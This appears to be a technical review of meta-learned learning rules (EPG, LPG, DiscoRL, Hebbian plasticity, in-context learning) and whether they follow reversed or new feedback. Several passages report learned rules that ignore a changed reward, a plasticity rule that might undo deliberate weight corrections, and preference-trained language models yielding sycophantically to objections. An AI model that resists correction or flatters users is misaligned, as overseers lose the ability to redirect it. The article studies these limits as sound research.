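Suppose a user reverses the reward to make the hopper go backward. With the basic hand-written loss, the same recorded experience would produce the opposite update, because $R$ changes sign. The learned loss contains no $R$, so its update would be identical, and a new agent would still learn to hop forward. An agent that earned 2 points per step under the old reward would earn −2 under the new one, and hopping faster would lower its score further. On the arm tasks, the user could still move the target, but a reward for keeping away from it would have no effect.

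The user would have to bypass the learned loss, for example by training the agent with PPO. Evolving a new loss would take a lot of computation, since on one of the arm tasks it took each of 256 parallel workers about 196 million steps. Restoring some of the hand-written loss would let the new reward affect training, but the learned part would keep training the agent toward the old goal.

### Goals on the other side

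In one of the tasks where EPG's loss does receive reward, some hoppers are rewarded for going forward and others for going backward. Agents trained with the learned loss tried both directions before settling on the rewarded one. This shows that a learned loss can come to use reward when the training tasks require it, but it doesn't test an unfamiliar reward, because meta-training included both directions.

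The GoalAnt experiment came closer to such a test. A four-legged robot had to reach a goal that was always to its right in meta-training and to its left in the test. On familiar goals, RL² succeeded almost immediately, while EPG took 8,192 steps to train an agent from random weights to about the same final performance.

With goals on the left, RL² kept walking right, though more slowly. *Evolved Policy Gradients* interprets the lower speed as a reaction to the unexpected rewards. If so, the feedback changed RL²'s behavior, but not enough to make it turn around. MAML also walked the wrong way after its usual single gradient step. After ten gradient steps, each using 8,192 timesteps of experience, it outperformed RL² but still learned much more slowly than EPG, which quickly trained agents to reach the goals on the left.

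It is unclear how much of this success came from reward, because the paper describes the loss's inputs in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the loss received the goal's location, but according to the appendix, the location was hidden and the loss received a reward for speed toward the goal. If the appendix is right, the loss responded correctly when rewards began to favor movement to the left. If the main text is right, the loss may have learned only to favor movement toward a given location, which works on either side and needs no reward.

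EPG was less robust to longer training. A loss that was evolved over runs of 128 updates trained hoppers well for about that long, but when training continued to 1,536 updates, performance declined and then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by starting inner loops from policies saved in earlier rounds of meta-training, so that the loss also had to improve partly trained agents. ELO later used much the same fix for learned optimizers.

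### Training on one robot and testing on another

Kirsch and colleagues tested whether a learned loss could train an agent in a completely different environment. They used a simulated cheetah, a hopper and a lunar lander, and compared their method, MetaGenRL, with EPG, RL² and hand-written algorithms. The table gives average returns.

| Meta-training | Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
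| Cheetah and hopper | MetaGenRL | 2,185 | 2,439 | 18 (unseen) |
| Cheetah and hopper | EPG | −571 | 20 | −540 (unseen) |
| Cheetah and hopper | RL² | 5,180 | 289 | −479 (unseen) |
| Lander and cheetah | MetaGenRL | 2,552 | 2,363 (unseen) | 258 |
| Lander and cheetah | EPG | −701 | 8 (unseen) | −707 |
| Lander and cheetah | RL² | 2,218 | 5 (unseen) | 283 |
| None | PPO | 1,455 | 1,894 | 187 |
| None | DDPG with TD3 improvements | 8,315 | 2,718 | 288 |

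RL² failed on the lander when meta-training excluded it, scoring −479, compared with 283 when meta-training included it. The version that failed scored 5,180 on the cheetah, which it had trained on, but the size of that gap means little because the two environments use different scoring scales.

MetaGenRL did almost as well on the hopper when meta-training had excluded it (2,363) as when meta-training had included it (2,439), and beat PPO both times. In further tests, a loss meta-trained only on the lander scored 4,366 on the unseen cheetah, more than either loss in the table that had trained on the cheetah. MetaGenRL's loss receives no observations of the environment, so its success on the unseen hopper must have depended on reward, either directly or through the critic's estimates. When Kirsch and colleagues removed those estimates, test agents made no meaningful progress.

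MetaGenRL struggled more on the unseen lander, where it averaged 18, well below PPO's 187. Many runs went well, but others got stuck early and pulled down the average. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that the loss could no longer train beginners because most agents were already competent late in meta-training. EPG's loss had the opposite weakness because its early training included no experienced agents.

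EPG did badly even in familiar environments, perhaps partly because the test was so long. Its inner loops in meta-training lasted about 8,200 steps, while the test ran for a million, far beyond the point where performance had collapsed in the earlier hopper experiment.

### Hiding the world from the rule

MetaGenRL still depends on a hand-written critic. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which also learns what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. At each step $t$, the rule receives

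$$x_t = \big[\, r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi_w(a_t \mid s_t),\; y_w(s_t),\; y_w(s_{t+1}) \,\big]$$

These are the reward, a flag for the end of the attempt, the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count), the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next situations. Each prediction $y$ is a list of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The rule reads the steps in reverse, so what happened later can affect how it treats an earlier action. It then produces two targets, $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{y}$, and the agent's weights change by

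$$\Delta w \propto \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)\, \hat{\pi} \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_w D_{\text{KL}}\big(y_w(s) \,\|\, \hat{y}\big)$$

The action becomes more likely when $\hat{\pi}$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The other term moves the agent's predictions toward $\hat{y}$ by reducing a standard measure of the difference between the two probability distributions.

LPG's inputs don't include the situation or which action was taken, so the rule can't learn that a certain object is good or that moving left is usually correct. Most of its training worlds were small grids with objects worth +1 or −1, and from these it could learn how to treat an action that leads to either reward. Swapping the values of two objects in such a grid would give the rule an ordinary learning problem, because it never had any information about which object was which.

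After meta-training on these toy worlds alone, LPG trained agents to above-human scores on 14 Atari games. It did worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-written algorithm, but better on a few games. Performance on Atari improved as Oh and colleagues added more kinds of training worlds, especially ones in which the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end.

Adding environments did not clearly help MetaGenRL, possibly because it used the same learning rate for agents in every environment. Oh and colleagues found that sharing a rate gives the outer loop contradictory signals, because an update that is too large in one environment can be too small in another. LPG therefore tries different learning rates during meta-training and favors those that work in each environment. A person still has to choose the learning rate for a new environment.

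### Built-in symmetries

*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) explains why such restrictions help. A rule that treats all levers alike cannot store a preference for one of them, as a memory-based agent can, so it must use the rewards to find the better lever. It could still ignore reward and choose at random, but it would then score poorly in meta-training.

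A learning rule is permutation invariant if renumbering the inputs or actions doesn't otherwise change how it learns. Ordinary backpropagation has this property if the starting weights are random and the loss treats all actions alike.

To test whether the symmetry itself matters, the researchers built it into an agent called SymLA, which replaces each weight of an ordinary network with a tiny recurrent network. The tiny networks all share the same parameters, but each has its own memory and receives the reward. The agent learns by changing these memories, without backpropagation.

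Researchers trained SymLA and a standard memory-based agent on a grid where a heart gave +1 and a trap gave −1. The standard agent went for hearts from the beginning of each life, while SymLA started with almost no reward and gradually learned which object to collect. When the researchers swapped the rewards, SymLA learned to collect traps, but the standard agent kept collecting hearts and earned negative rewards. Both agents learn through memory and receive the reward, so SymLA's symmetry is probably the reason for the difference.

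This guarantee covers only some new rewards. Swapping the values of the heart and the trap is equivalent to swapping two inputs, which SymLA handles by design. Giving both objects a reward of −1 is not a rearrangement of the rewards used in meta-training, so symmetry does not guarantee that the agent would learn to avoid both. Meta-training on a narrow range of tasks can also limit generalization. When meta-trained only on problems with two levers, SymLA learned a specialized strategy that generalized poorly to more levers.

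SymLA also transferred from a grid world to balancing a pole on a cart, where the standard agent failed. This transfer required randomly scrambling the grid observations during meta-training, because the grid supplied only zeros and ones while the cart's readings vary continuously.

### Choosing better training environments

How well LPG's learned rule works in new environments depends partly on the environments used to train it. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) meta-trained LPG on different sets of grid worlds and tested the resulting rules on simplified Atari games. Performance rose with the number of random grids, but five grids designed by people to include chance and delayed consequences produced a better rule than 64 random ones.

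Their method, GROOVE, finds informative grids automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with a hand-written algorithm, and computes what the researchers call algorithmic regret:

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{hand}} - V_{\text{learned}}$$

Each $V$ is an agent's expected return at the end of training. If the hand-written algorithm reaches 0.9 and the learned rule 0.2, the regret is 0.7, and the grid becomes more likely to appear again in meta-training. An impossible grid on which both agents score 0 has no regret. Comparing the learned rule with a perfect policy instead worked less well. The researchers suspect that this comparison selects artificially difficult grids because it ignores how long a task takes to learn.

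GROOVE beat LPG on 39 Atari games, lost on 17 and tied on one. On unseen grids, LPG earned less than 75% of A2C's return nearly three times as often as GROOVE did. Both rules scored well below the best hand-written algorithms on Atari.

The same regret could help find rewards that a learned rule fails to follow, because the grids vary in the value of their objects as well as in their layout. If the learned rule failed to follow a pattern of rewards that A2C could learn from, the regret would be high and meta-training would return to that grid. Jackson and colleagues didn't test this separately, and it would work only for rewards that the grid generator can produce.

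### Rules that people can read

A learned rule can also be a formula. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched through about 20,000 small programs, each of which computes a loss from the situation, action, reward and next situation. Some searches began with the loss of DQN, a well-known algorithm that estimates the future reward $Q$ of each action:

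$$L = \Big( Q(s_t, a_t) - \big( r_t + \gamma \max_a Q_{\text{targ}}(s_{t+1}, a) \big) \Big)^2$$

The search produced two modified formulas that generalized to other control tasks, grid worlds and Atari games. When the search started from random programs, it rediscovered the established method of temporal-difference learning.

When an update rule is a formula, we can work out how it will respond to any reward before training an agent. For example, suppose an agent trained with DQN's loss has a current estimate of 1 and the next situation is worth nothing. A reward of 5 pushes the estimate up toward 5, and a reward of −5 pushes it down toward −5. A reward of 5,000 pushes it up toward 5,000, although a push that large could make training unstable. When the rule is a neural network, we have no such assurance about rewards outside its training range.

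Co-Reyes and colleagues automatically discarded programs in which the agent's weights had no connection to the loss. A similar check could discard programs in which the reward has no connection to the loss. This would exclude rules like EPG's reward-free loss, but a rule that passed could still respond to the reward in the wrong direction.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL extends LPG's approach to a much larger scale. Its meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. The agent's weights then change to bring its outputs closer to these targets. As in LPG, most of the predictions have no preset meaning. *disco rl*, the project's web page (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), reports that the agents came to predict events such as large rewards, and how random their own future choices would be.

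The researchers meta-trained two versions of the rule. They trained Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two unseen collections, ProcGen, which has varied levels, and DMLab-30, which has three-dimensional tasks. For Disco103, they added both collections to the meta-training. They tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

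Disco57's main result is a score of 13.86 on Atari, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score averages the middle half of the results, and on the usual Atari scale random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. According to the notes, Disco57 did better than earlier hand-designed rules. But it was meta-trained on these games, so the score measures performance within its training distribution.

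The unseen benchmarks are better evidence of generalization. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performed well on them, although their observations and actions were very different from those in meta-training, and that it could train much larger agents than those used in meta-training. The rule also improved as the training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex.

### Independent tests of Disco103

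The researchers released Disco103, so others could test it. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents on six tasks and compared it with DQN. Four of the tasks were Atari games, in which the agents received the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of images. Gaspard also meta-trained a new rule, GREMLIN, with the same design as Disco103 but using far less computation. The table gives average returns over five agents after 4 million steps.

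| Task | Rule before meta-training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four tasks and better on two, although its lead on Seaquest was small compared with the variation between agents. It clearly trained agents to earn more reward on Acrobot and the lander, which were not in its meta-training. On Breakout, it did hardly better than a rule with random weights, even though that game was in its meta-training. The different kinds of agent and observation, or the short training time, may have mattered more there than whether the game was familiar.

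GREMLIN's own meta-training offers a better test of unfamiliar rewards. Gaspard generated 16 games with random neural networks. In each game, one network picks a preferred action for every situation, and another scores the situation that follows:

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{action differs from the preferred one}] + \tfrac{1}{2} f(s_{t+1})$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $f$ lies between −1 and 1. The preferred actions differ from game to game, so an agent can't do well in every game with one fixed habit. On four further games that weren't in meta-training, GREMLIN closed an average of 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN.

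Disco103 was meta-trained on games made by people and had never trained on rewards from random networks. GREMLIN had trained on such rewards, but it earned more than Disco103 on only nine of the 16 games in GREMLIN's own training set, with two agents per game. Disco103 therefore seems able to follow this unfamiliar kind of reward.

Disco103 met a different kind of shift in tests by Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, who trained agents beside a partner that was also learning. In that setting, a rising reward need not mean that the agent has improved. Let $J(F, P)$ be the return of agent $F$ with partner $P$, and let 0 and $T$ mark the start and end of training. The agent's own contribution is

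$$J(F_T, P_0) - J(F_0, P_0)$$

which pairs the trained agent with the untrained partner. In a short navigation experiment, the team's return rose by 1.07, but this measure fell by 0.12. The agent had become slightly worse with its original partner, and the team's progress came from the partner's learning and from how well the two now fitted together.

With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard algorithm for teams, with both training partners and unfamiliar ones. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their training partners but 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, while Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. The agents' weights were fixed in the tests with unfamiliar partners, so these scores measure the behavior each rule produced, not how fast it could adapt to a new partner.

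### New games, the same kind of number

Atari, NetHack and random neural games require very different things of an agent, but they all give reward as a number at each step, with higher numbers for better results. Meta-training builds that meaning into the update rule. If a user connected the reward input to a measure of damage, where lower is better, a rule like LPG would probably train the agent to cause more damage. The user would have to reverse the sign to prevent this.

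Rescaling can also remove differences in the size of rewards. *Evolved Policy Gradients* rescales rewards automatically using their running average and spread, but LPG's equations don't include this step.

A written correction is a bigger change, because neither LPG nor DiscoRL has an input for a sentence such as "stop pushing the crate". Someone could translate the sentence into a reward of −1 for each push, which would give the rule a familiar kind of signal. Whether the agent learned what the user meant would then depend on the translation. If pulling could also damage the crate, for example, the agent might learn to pull it instead.

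The effect of a reward also depends on when it arrives. LPG updates the agent every 20 steps and ties each reward to the step at which it arrives. Its predictions can carry information about rewards back to earlier situations, which lets it handle delays within a game. But if a person reviews a finished run the next day and objects to something at step 300, someone has to attach the penalty to that step in the stored record. If the penalty arrives during a later run instead, the rule will apply it to whatever the agent is doing then.

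## Do meta-learned synaptic plasticity rules work outside the tasks they were evolved for?

Learned reinforcement-learning rules such as LPG and DiscoRL always receive a reward signal. Many plasticity rules instead use only the activity of the neurons that each connection joins. Such a rule can help a robot cope with an unfamiliar injury, because the robot's sensors register the injury, but it can't redirect the robot if the user wants something else. Plasticity rules that do receive feedback can follow new goals, though researchers have mostly tested them with goals and signals close to those in meta-training.

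### One update by hand

Najarro and Risi's robot uses a Hebbian rule, named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Suppose the sending neuron's activity is $o_i = 0.5$, the receiving neuron's is $o_j = 0.8$, and evolution has set $\eta = 0.1$, $A = 1$, $B = 0.5$, $C = -0.5$ and $D = 0.1$. The weight then changes by

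$$\eta \, (A \, o_i o_j + B \, o_i + C \, o_j + D) = 0.1 \times (0.4 + 0.25 - 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.035$$

The weight rises by 0.035 whether the robot has just done what its user wanted or the opposite, because the formula does not depend on reward.

A three-factor rule multiplies the two activities by a signal $m$ that goes to the whole network:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, m \, o_i o_j$$

With the same activities, the weight rises by 0.04 after a reward of $m = +1$ and falls by 0.04 after a punishment of $m = -1$. Reversing the sign of $m$ therefore reverses the update at every connection.

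Reward can also reach a Hebbian rule indirectly, through the activity of an input neuron. If that neuron's activity is +1 after a reward and −1 after a punishment, the product $o_i o_j$ changes sign for its outgoing connections. Reward affects other connections only if the input neuron changes the activity of the neurons they join, which depends on the rest of the network.

A third factor doesn't always carry outside feedback, either. In *Hebbian and Gradient-based Plasticity Enables Robust Memory and Rapid Learning in RNNs* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the network generates this signal itself. The signal stays between 0 and 0.2, so it can speed up or slow down learning but can't reverse an update. In some tasks, the network receives the correct answer as part of its input and has to learn to use it. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025)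 applies the same approach to transformers, with plasticity driven only by the network's activity or by a target it generates. In both designs, an outside correction can affect learning only as another input.

### A changed body and a changed goal

Suppose a walking robot loses the use of a leg. Its goal is still to walk forward, and its sensors show that the leg isn't moving properly. A plasticity rule can use those readings to reorganize the robot's gait without any information about how well it is walking.

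Suppose the robot is intact, but its user now wants it to walk backward. The sensor readings stay the same when the goal changes, so only feedback can convey the change. A rule that receives no feedback must behave the same way under both goals. Recovery from an injury is therefore no evidence that a system responds to feedback, although both abilities are often called adaptation.

To test recovery from new damage, Najarro and Risi evolved plasticity rules and, for comparison, networks with fixed weights on an intact four-legged robot and on one with a damaged right front leg. They then tested both on a robot with a damaged left front leg. The table gives the average distance traveled.

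| Body | In evolution? | Plasticity rule | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | Yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | No | 452 | 68 |

With the unfamiliar injury, the robot travelled more than six times as far using the plasticity rule as it did using fixed weights. That was still less than half the distance it covered using the rule with either familiar body. Fixed weights did better on the familiar bodies. These figures come from the best networks of a single evolutionary run, and performance with the new injury varied widely among the Hebbian networks. Najarro and Risi expect that reliable recovery would require evolving the rules on many bodies with random damage.

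The rule also repaired damage to the network. When the researchers set a third of the weights to zero during a walk, the weights recovered within about ten time steps. The rule might also undo deliberate corrections to the robot, so retraining the weights might have no lasting effect unless someone also changed the rule or switched it off. The researchers only deleted weights, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to weights retrained for a new goal.

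Evolution selected these robots for distance along one fixed axis, so the experiment didn't test how they respond to a changed goal. Najarro and Risi suggest that a third factor could be particularly important if a robot also received reward and had to adapt to new goals.

### Sharing rules between connections

The robot's network has 12,288 connections, each with its own rule of five numbers. That many parameters could encode a memorized solution. The $D$ term in each rule pushes its connection in the same direction at every step, whatever the neurons do, so thousands of separate $D$ values could steer the network toward a predetermined pattern of weights. If all connections shared one rule, $D$ would push them all equally, and any useful differences between them would have to come from their starting weights or the robot's experience.

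Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, examine this idea, named for the fact that a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. They point to related work by Pedersen and Risi, *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (2021), which grouped similar rules so that many connections shared one. Agents with fewer distinct rules generalized better to unseen environments. This tested recovery, because the goal stayed the same. Sharing rules doesn't give them access to reward, so on its own it can't help a robot follow a new goal.

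### Learning from labels

In *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules* (2021), Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues train a whole network with one small rule that receives the correct answers. Each neuron holds at least two numbers, one for signals going forward from the input and one for feedback going backward from the output. After each guess, the feedback number is +1 at the output neuron for the correct class and −1 at the others. The rule sends this feedback backward through the network and changes each connection according to products of the numbers at its two ends. It uses neither a loss function nor a gradient.

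The researchers meta-trained the rule on MNIST handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They then used the rule to train new networks on full-size digits, letters, pictures of clothing and a simple logical function. These networks at first learned faster than networks trained by gradient descent, but after about 100 steps the gradient descent networks caught up and kept improving. Meta-training had covered runs of at most 50 steps.

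Depth caused a more serious failure. Rules meta-trained on networks with two hidden layers could train a network with one, but diverged on a network with four. Rules meta-trained on networks with four hidden layers worked on networks with one to three and on a network with ten. As with learned optimizers, a rule could receive suitable feedback and still become unstable on a larger network.

Each new dataset gave the network a new goal, because the labels determined which answers were correct. The network started from random weights each time, and the labels did not change meaning during training. Swapping the shirt and shoe labels before training should not affect how well a network learns, because the rule treats all output neurons alike. Swapping them halfway through training would be a harder test, because the network would first have to unlearn its earlier answers.

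Sandler and colleagues also checked whether their rule was ordinary gradient descent in disguise. If the updates followed the gradient of some loss, every pair of weights $w_k$ and $w_m$ would satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \Delta w_k}{\partial w_m} = \frac{\partial \Delta w_m}{\partial w_k}$$

because both sides would be the same second derivative of that loss. In a small network, the two sides differed. The usual guarantee that a small enough step lowers the loss therefore doesn't apply to this rule, although some other measure of error might still fall steadily.

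### Learning from distorted errors

Backpropagation sends errors backward through the same weights that carry signals forward, and the brain has no known equivalent of this. Feedback alignment instead sends errors through fixed random connections, which distort them, and it works poorly in deep networks trained on little data. Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways*, searched for a plasticity rule that could make better use of these distorted errors.

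In each task, a network with random starting weights received 250 handwritten characters, one at a time, and had to sort them into five classes. Feedback alignment reached about 25 percent accuracy, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing, while backpropagation reached about 70 percent. After about 300 rounds of meta-training, the learned rule came close to backpropagation.

Meta-training began with ten candidate terms and penalized large coefficients, which pushed the less useful ones toward zero. Three terms remained. If $y$ stands for activity and $e$ for error, the update to a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is

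$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\theta_0 \, e_j y_i \;-\; \theta_2 \, e_j e_i \;+\; \theta_9 \, O_{ij}$$

The term with $\theta_0$ is ordinary error correction. The term with $\theta_2$ gradually makes the forward weights resemble the random backward ones, so later errors are less distorted. Adding this term at every layer of a three-layer network reduced the angle between the distorted and true errors at the last hidden layer from 82 to 28 degrees. (At 90 degrees, the distorted error would contain no information about the true direction.) The last term, Oja's rule, depends only on activities and current weights, and helps the network extract features without using the labels.

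We can use the formula to work out what a reversed error would do. Suppose $e_j = 0.5$, $e_i = 0.2$, $y_i = 1$, and both $\theta_0$ and $\theta_2$ are 0.01. Leaving Oja's rule aside, the update is −0.005 − 0.001 = −0.006. If every error changes sign, the error-correction term becomes +0.005, but the $\theta_2$ term stays at −0.001 because it multiplies two errors. The update is now +0.004, so the weight moves the other way, as it should, but by less. If $\theta_2$ were more than five times $\theta_0$, this weight would move in the same direction under both errors. A rule can therefore have an error input and still fail to reverse some of its updates when the error reverses.

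The experiments tested new combinations of character classes, using the same kind of error signal as in meta-training. As in Sandler and colleagues' work, the labels set a new goal at the start of each task and did not change during the task.

### Rewards that change partway through

Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, tested both recovery and a changed goal. Their agent, MetODS, combines the current situation, its last action and the last reward into a list of activities $v$. It then alternates between two operations on a layer of plastic weights $W$, which in simplified form are

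$$\text{read: } v \leftarrow \sigma(Wv) \qquad\qquad \text{write: } \Delta W_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, v_i v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is a squashing function, and meta-training sets each $\alpha_{ij}$. The write step is Hebbian and has no separate third factor. Reward affects learning because it is one of the inputs that determine $v$.

To test recovery, the researchers disabled one motor of a simulated robot, a fault that never occurred in meta-training. MetODS kept a larger share of its performance than the other methods did.

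The test of a changed goal used a task that rewards the robot for moving in a certain direction. During meta-training, each run lasted 200 steps and rewarded one direction throughout. In the test, the robot went through five such runs in a row and kept its plastic weights from one run to the next, but the rewarded direction changed at random between runs. It therefore had to replace what it had just learned. With a four-legged robot, MetODS did about as well in later runs as in the first, while RL² and MAML did not. With the two-legged cheetah, MetODS had only a slight advantage over RL².

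This is the clearest evidence here that a learned plasticity rule can redirect behavior in response to reward. The directions were familiar from meta-training, and only the switches between them were new. Still, a learner that had never experienced a switch could have kept its earlier conclusion, as the ideal coin learner did for thousands of tosses.

MetODS did less well on unfamiliar tasks. Chalvidal and colleagues meta-trained agents on ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks and tested them on five others. Every method, including MetODS, had only modest success. The researchers limited each agent to 10 million steps of training, compared with 300 million in the original benchmark, and suspect that the agents lacked a systematic way to explore. MetODS may therefore have rarely reached the new rewards, so the result doesn't show that it failed to respond to them.

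A rule that receives reward can also pick up assumptions from its training tasks that mislead it on other tasks. In *Neuromorphic Hardware learns to learn*, Bohnstingl, Scherr and colleagues (2019) studied reward-based learning on a brain-inspired chip, using two families of two-lever problems. In one family, the levers' chances of paying out are independent. In the other, they always add up to 1, so a learner that finds the left lever pays out 80 percent of the time can infer that the right one pays out 20 percent of the time. A learner that made the same inference in the independent family might never try a right lever that pays out 90 percent of the time.

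In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) had the more ambitious aim of evolving agents that could learn tasks never encountered during evolution. These tasks require the agent to remember something within each attempt, such as a stimulus it must compare with a later one. The design has three nested loops. Evolution shapes the learner, the learner acquires a task over many attempts, and it stores the information it needs within each attempt. A new task changes the goal, because the same stimuli may call for a different response.

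### A learned third factor

The most recent design lets meta-training determine how feedback controls plasticity. In *AutoHebb* (2026), Levine, van Dijk and Kay use a main network to answer questions and a small control network to produce the third factor $m$. The control network receives the main network's internal activity and a feedback signal, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The plastic weights $P$ then change by a three-factor rule:

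$$P_{ij} \leftarrow \lambda P_{ij} + \eta \, m \, h_i h_j$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activities at the two ends of the connection, and $\lambda$ lets old changes fade. In the example worked by hand, $m$ was simply the reward. Here it is whatever the control network has learned to produce, so nothing in the formula guarantees that opposite feedback will have opposite effects.

In one task, the network had to learn a hidden ranking of eight new items in each episode. It compared neighboring items in 20 trials and received feedback on each answer, then had to rank pairs it had never compared. A second task was to learn which items belonged to the same group. The researchers also tested two tasks that were not in meta-training. Networks trained on ranking had to join two separate rankings into one, and networks trained on grouping had to add a new item to a group, each after only four linking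 trials. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about new pairs, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Hebbian rule with $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ | AutoHebb, one $m$ | AutoHebb, two $m$ signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 87.8 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Grouping | 84.4 | 94.5 | 93.3 |
| Joining two rankings | 83.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Adding an item to a group | 57.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The networks with the Hebbian rule must also have received some information about the correct answers, because the pairs alone don't reveal which end of a random ranking is the top. The table therefore compares different ways of using feedback rather than learning with feedback and learning without it. A learned third factor helped most when the network had to fit a new item into a group. AutoHebb also generalized from rankings of eight items to rankings of 20 or more.

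Each new ranking or grouping gives the network a new goal to learn from feedback, but the feedback always has the same form and meaning. Reversing the feedback would affect the two tasks differently. In a ranking task, feedback that is reversed from the start describes the same items in the opposite order, which is just another ranking, so AutoHebb should learn it normally. In a grouping task where A and B belong together and J does not, reversed feedback would indicate that A matches J and J matches B, but that A does not match B. No grouping fits those answers, so the network would face a kind of problem that never came up in meta-training.

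AutoHebb can also reduce its own plasticity. When Levine and colleagues showed it the same pair of items many times in a row, $m$ gradually shrank, and the network kept what it had learned about other pairs. The control network lowers plasticity as part of the learned rule, whereas ordinary networks can lose it as a side effect of long training. The reduction is useful as long as the repeated answer stays correct. If that answer changed, the network could learn the new one quickly only if the unexpected feedback made $m$ rise again.

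## Do language models follow feedback that contradicts what they learned in training?

Plasticity rules and learned reinforcement-learning rules accept feedback only in the form their designers built in. A language model accepts any feedback that someone can write down, such as a score, a correct answer, an objection or an error message. Feedback can therefore nearly always reach the model, but its effect depends on the model's fixed weights. In recent tests, large models often followed feedback that conflicted with their training, but not reliably. They made little use of numerical rewards and often missed the reversal of a rule they had worked out. The models that accepted good corrections most readily also tended to accept bad ones.

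### How a prompt can train a model

During pretraining, a model with weights $\theta$ learns to predict each token $x_t$ (a word or part of a word) from the text before it, by minimizing

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Nothing in this formula mentions learning from examples. But in many texts the early part helps to predict the rest, as in a vocabulary list or an exam script with the marker's corrections. Weights that use the early part predict better, so training favors them. After training, a user who supplies a context $C$ gets answers from the function

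$$f_C(x) = p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid C, x)$$

Changing $C$ changes the function but not $\theta$, so pretraining can be called an outer loop and in-context learning an inner one.

Pretraining is only loosely analogous to deliberate meta-training. Meta-training rewards a learner for doing better after feedback, while pretraining rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote, and people sometimes repeat a mistake after a correction. Developers then train the model further on human ratings, which adds another outer loop with its own bias. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites evidence that people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them. Training on these ratings can therefore teach a model to give in to objections whether or not they are right.

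### Learning a task or selecting one

Researchers also disagree about whether the inner loop involves any learning. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. The model might learn from the labels how to classify reviews, or it might only recognize the task and apply what it learned in pretraining. Random labels should ruin the prompt if the model learns from them, but do little harm if it only recognizes the task. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that prompts still work with random labels, which supports the view that the model only recognizes the task. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) also supports this view, since it found that small transformers trained on certain families of functions failed on functions outside them.

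Flipped labels provide a sharper test, because the familiar task and the examples call for opposite answers. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models 16 examples per class, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model with 90 percent accuracy on a two-class task should stay there if it ignores the flipped labels, fall to about 10 percent if it follows them fully, and fall to about 50 percent if they merely confuse it. In many model families, flipping the labels lowered the accuracy of large models but not of small ones. The exception was the SUBJ dataset, where models of every size shifted toward the flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports a rerun with 16 examples and 1,000 test prompts per dataset, in which larger models again overrode their pretraining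 more easily.

Following flipped labels is still harder than following ordinary ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels, even when given as many examples as their context allowed. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed far more examples to flip its labels than to adopt a persona.

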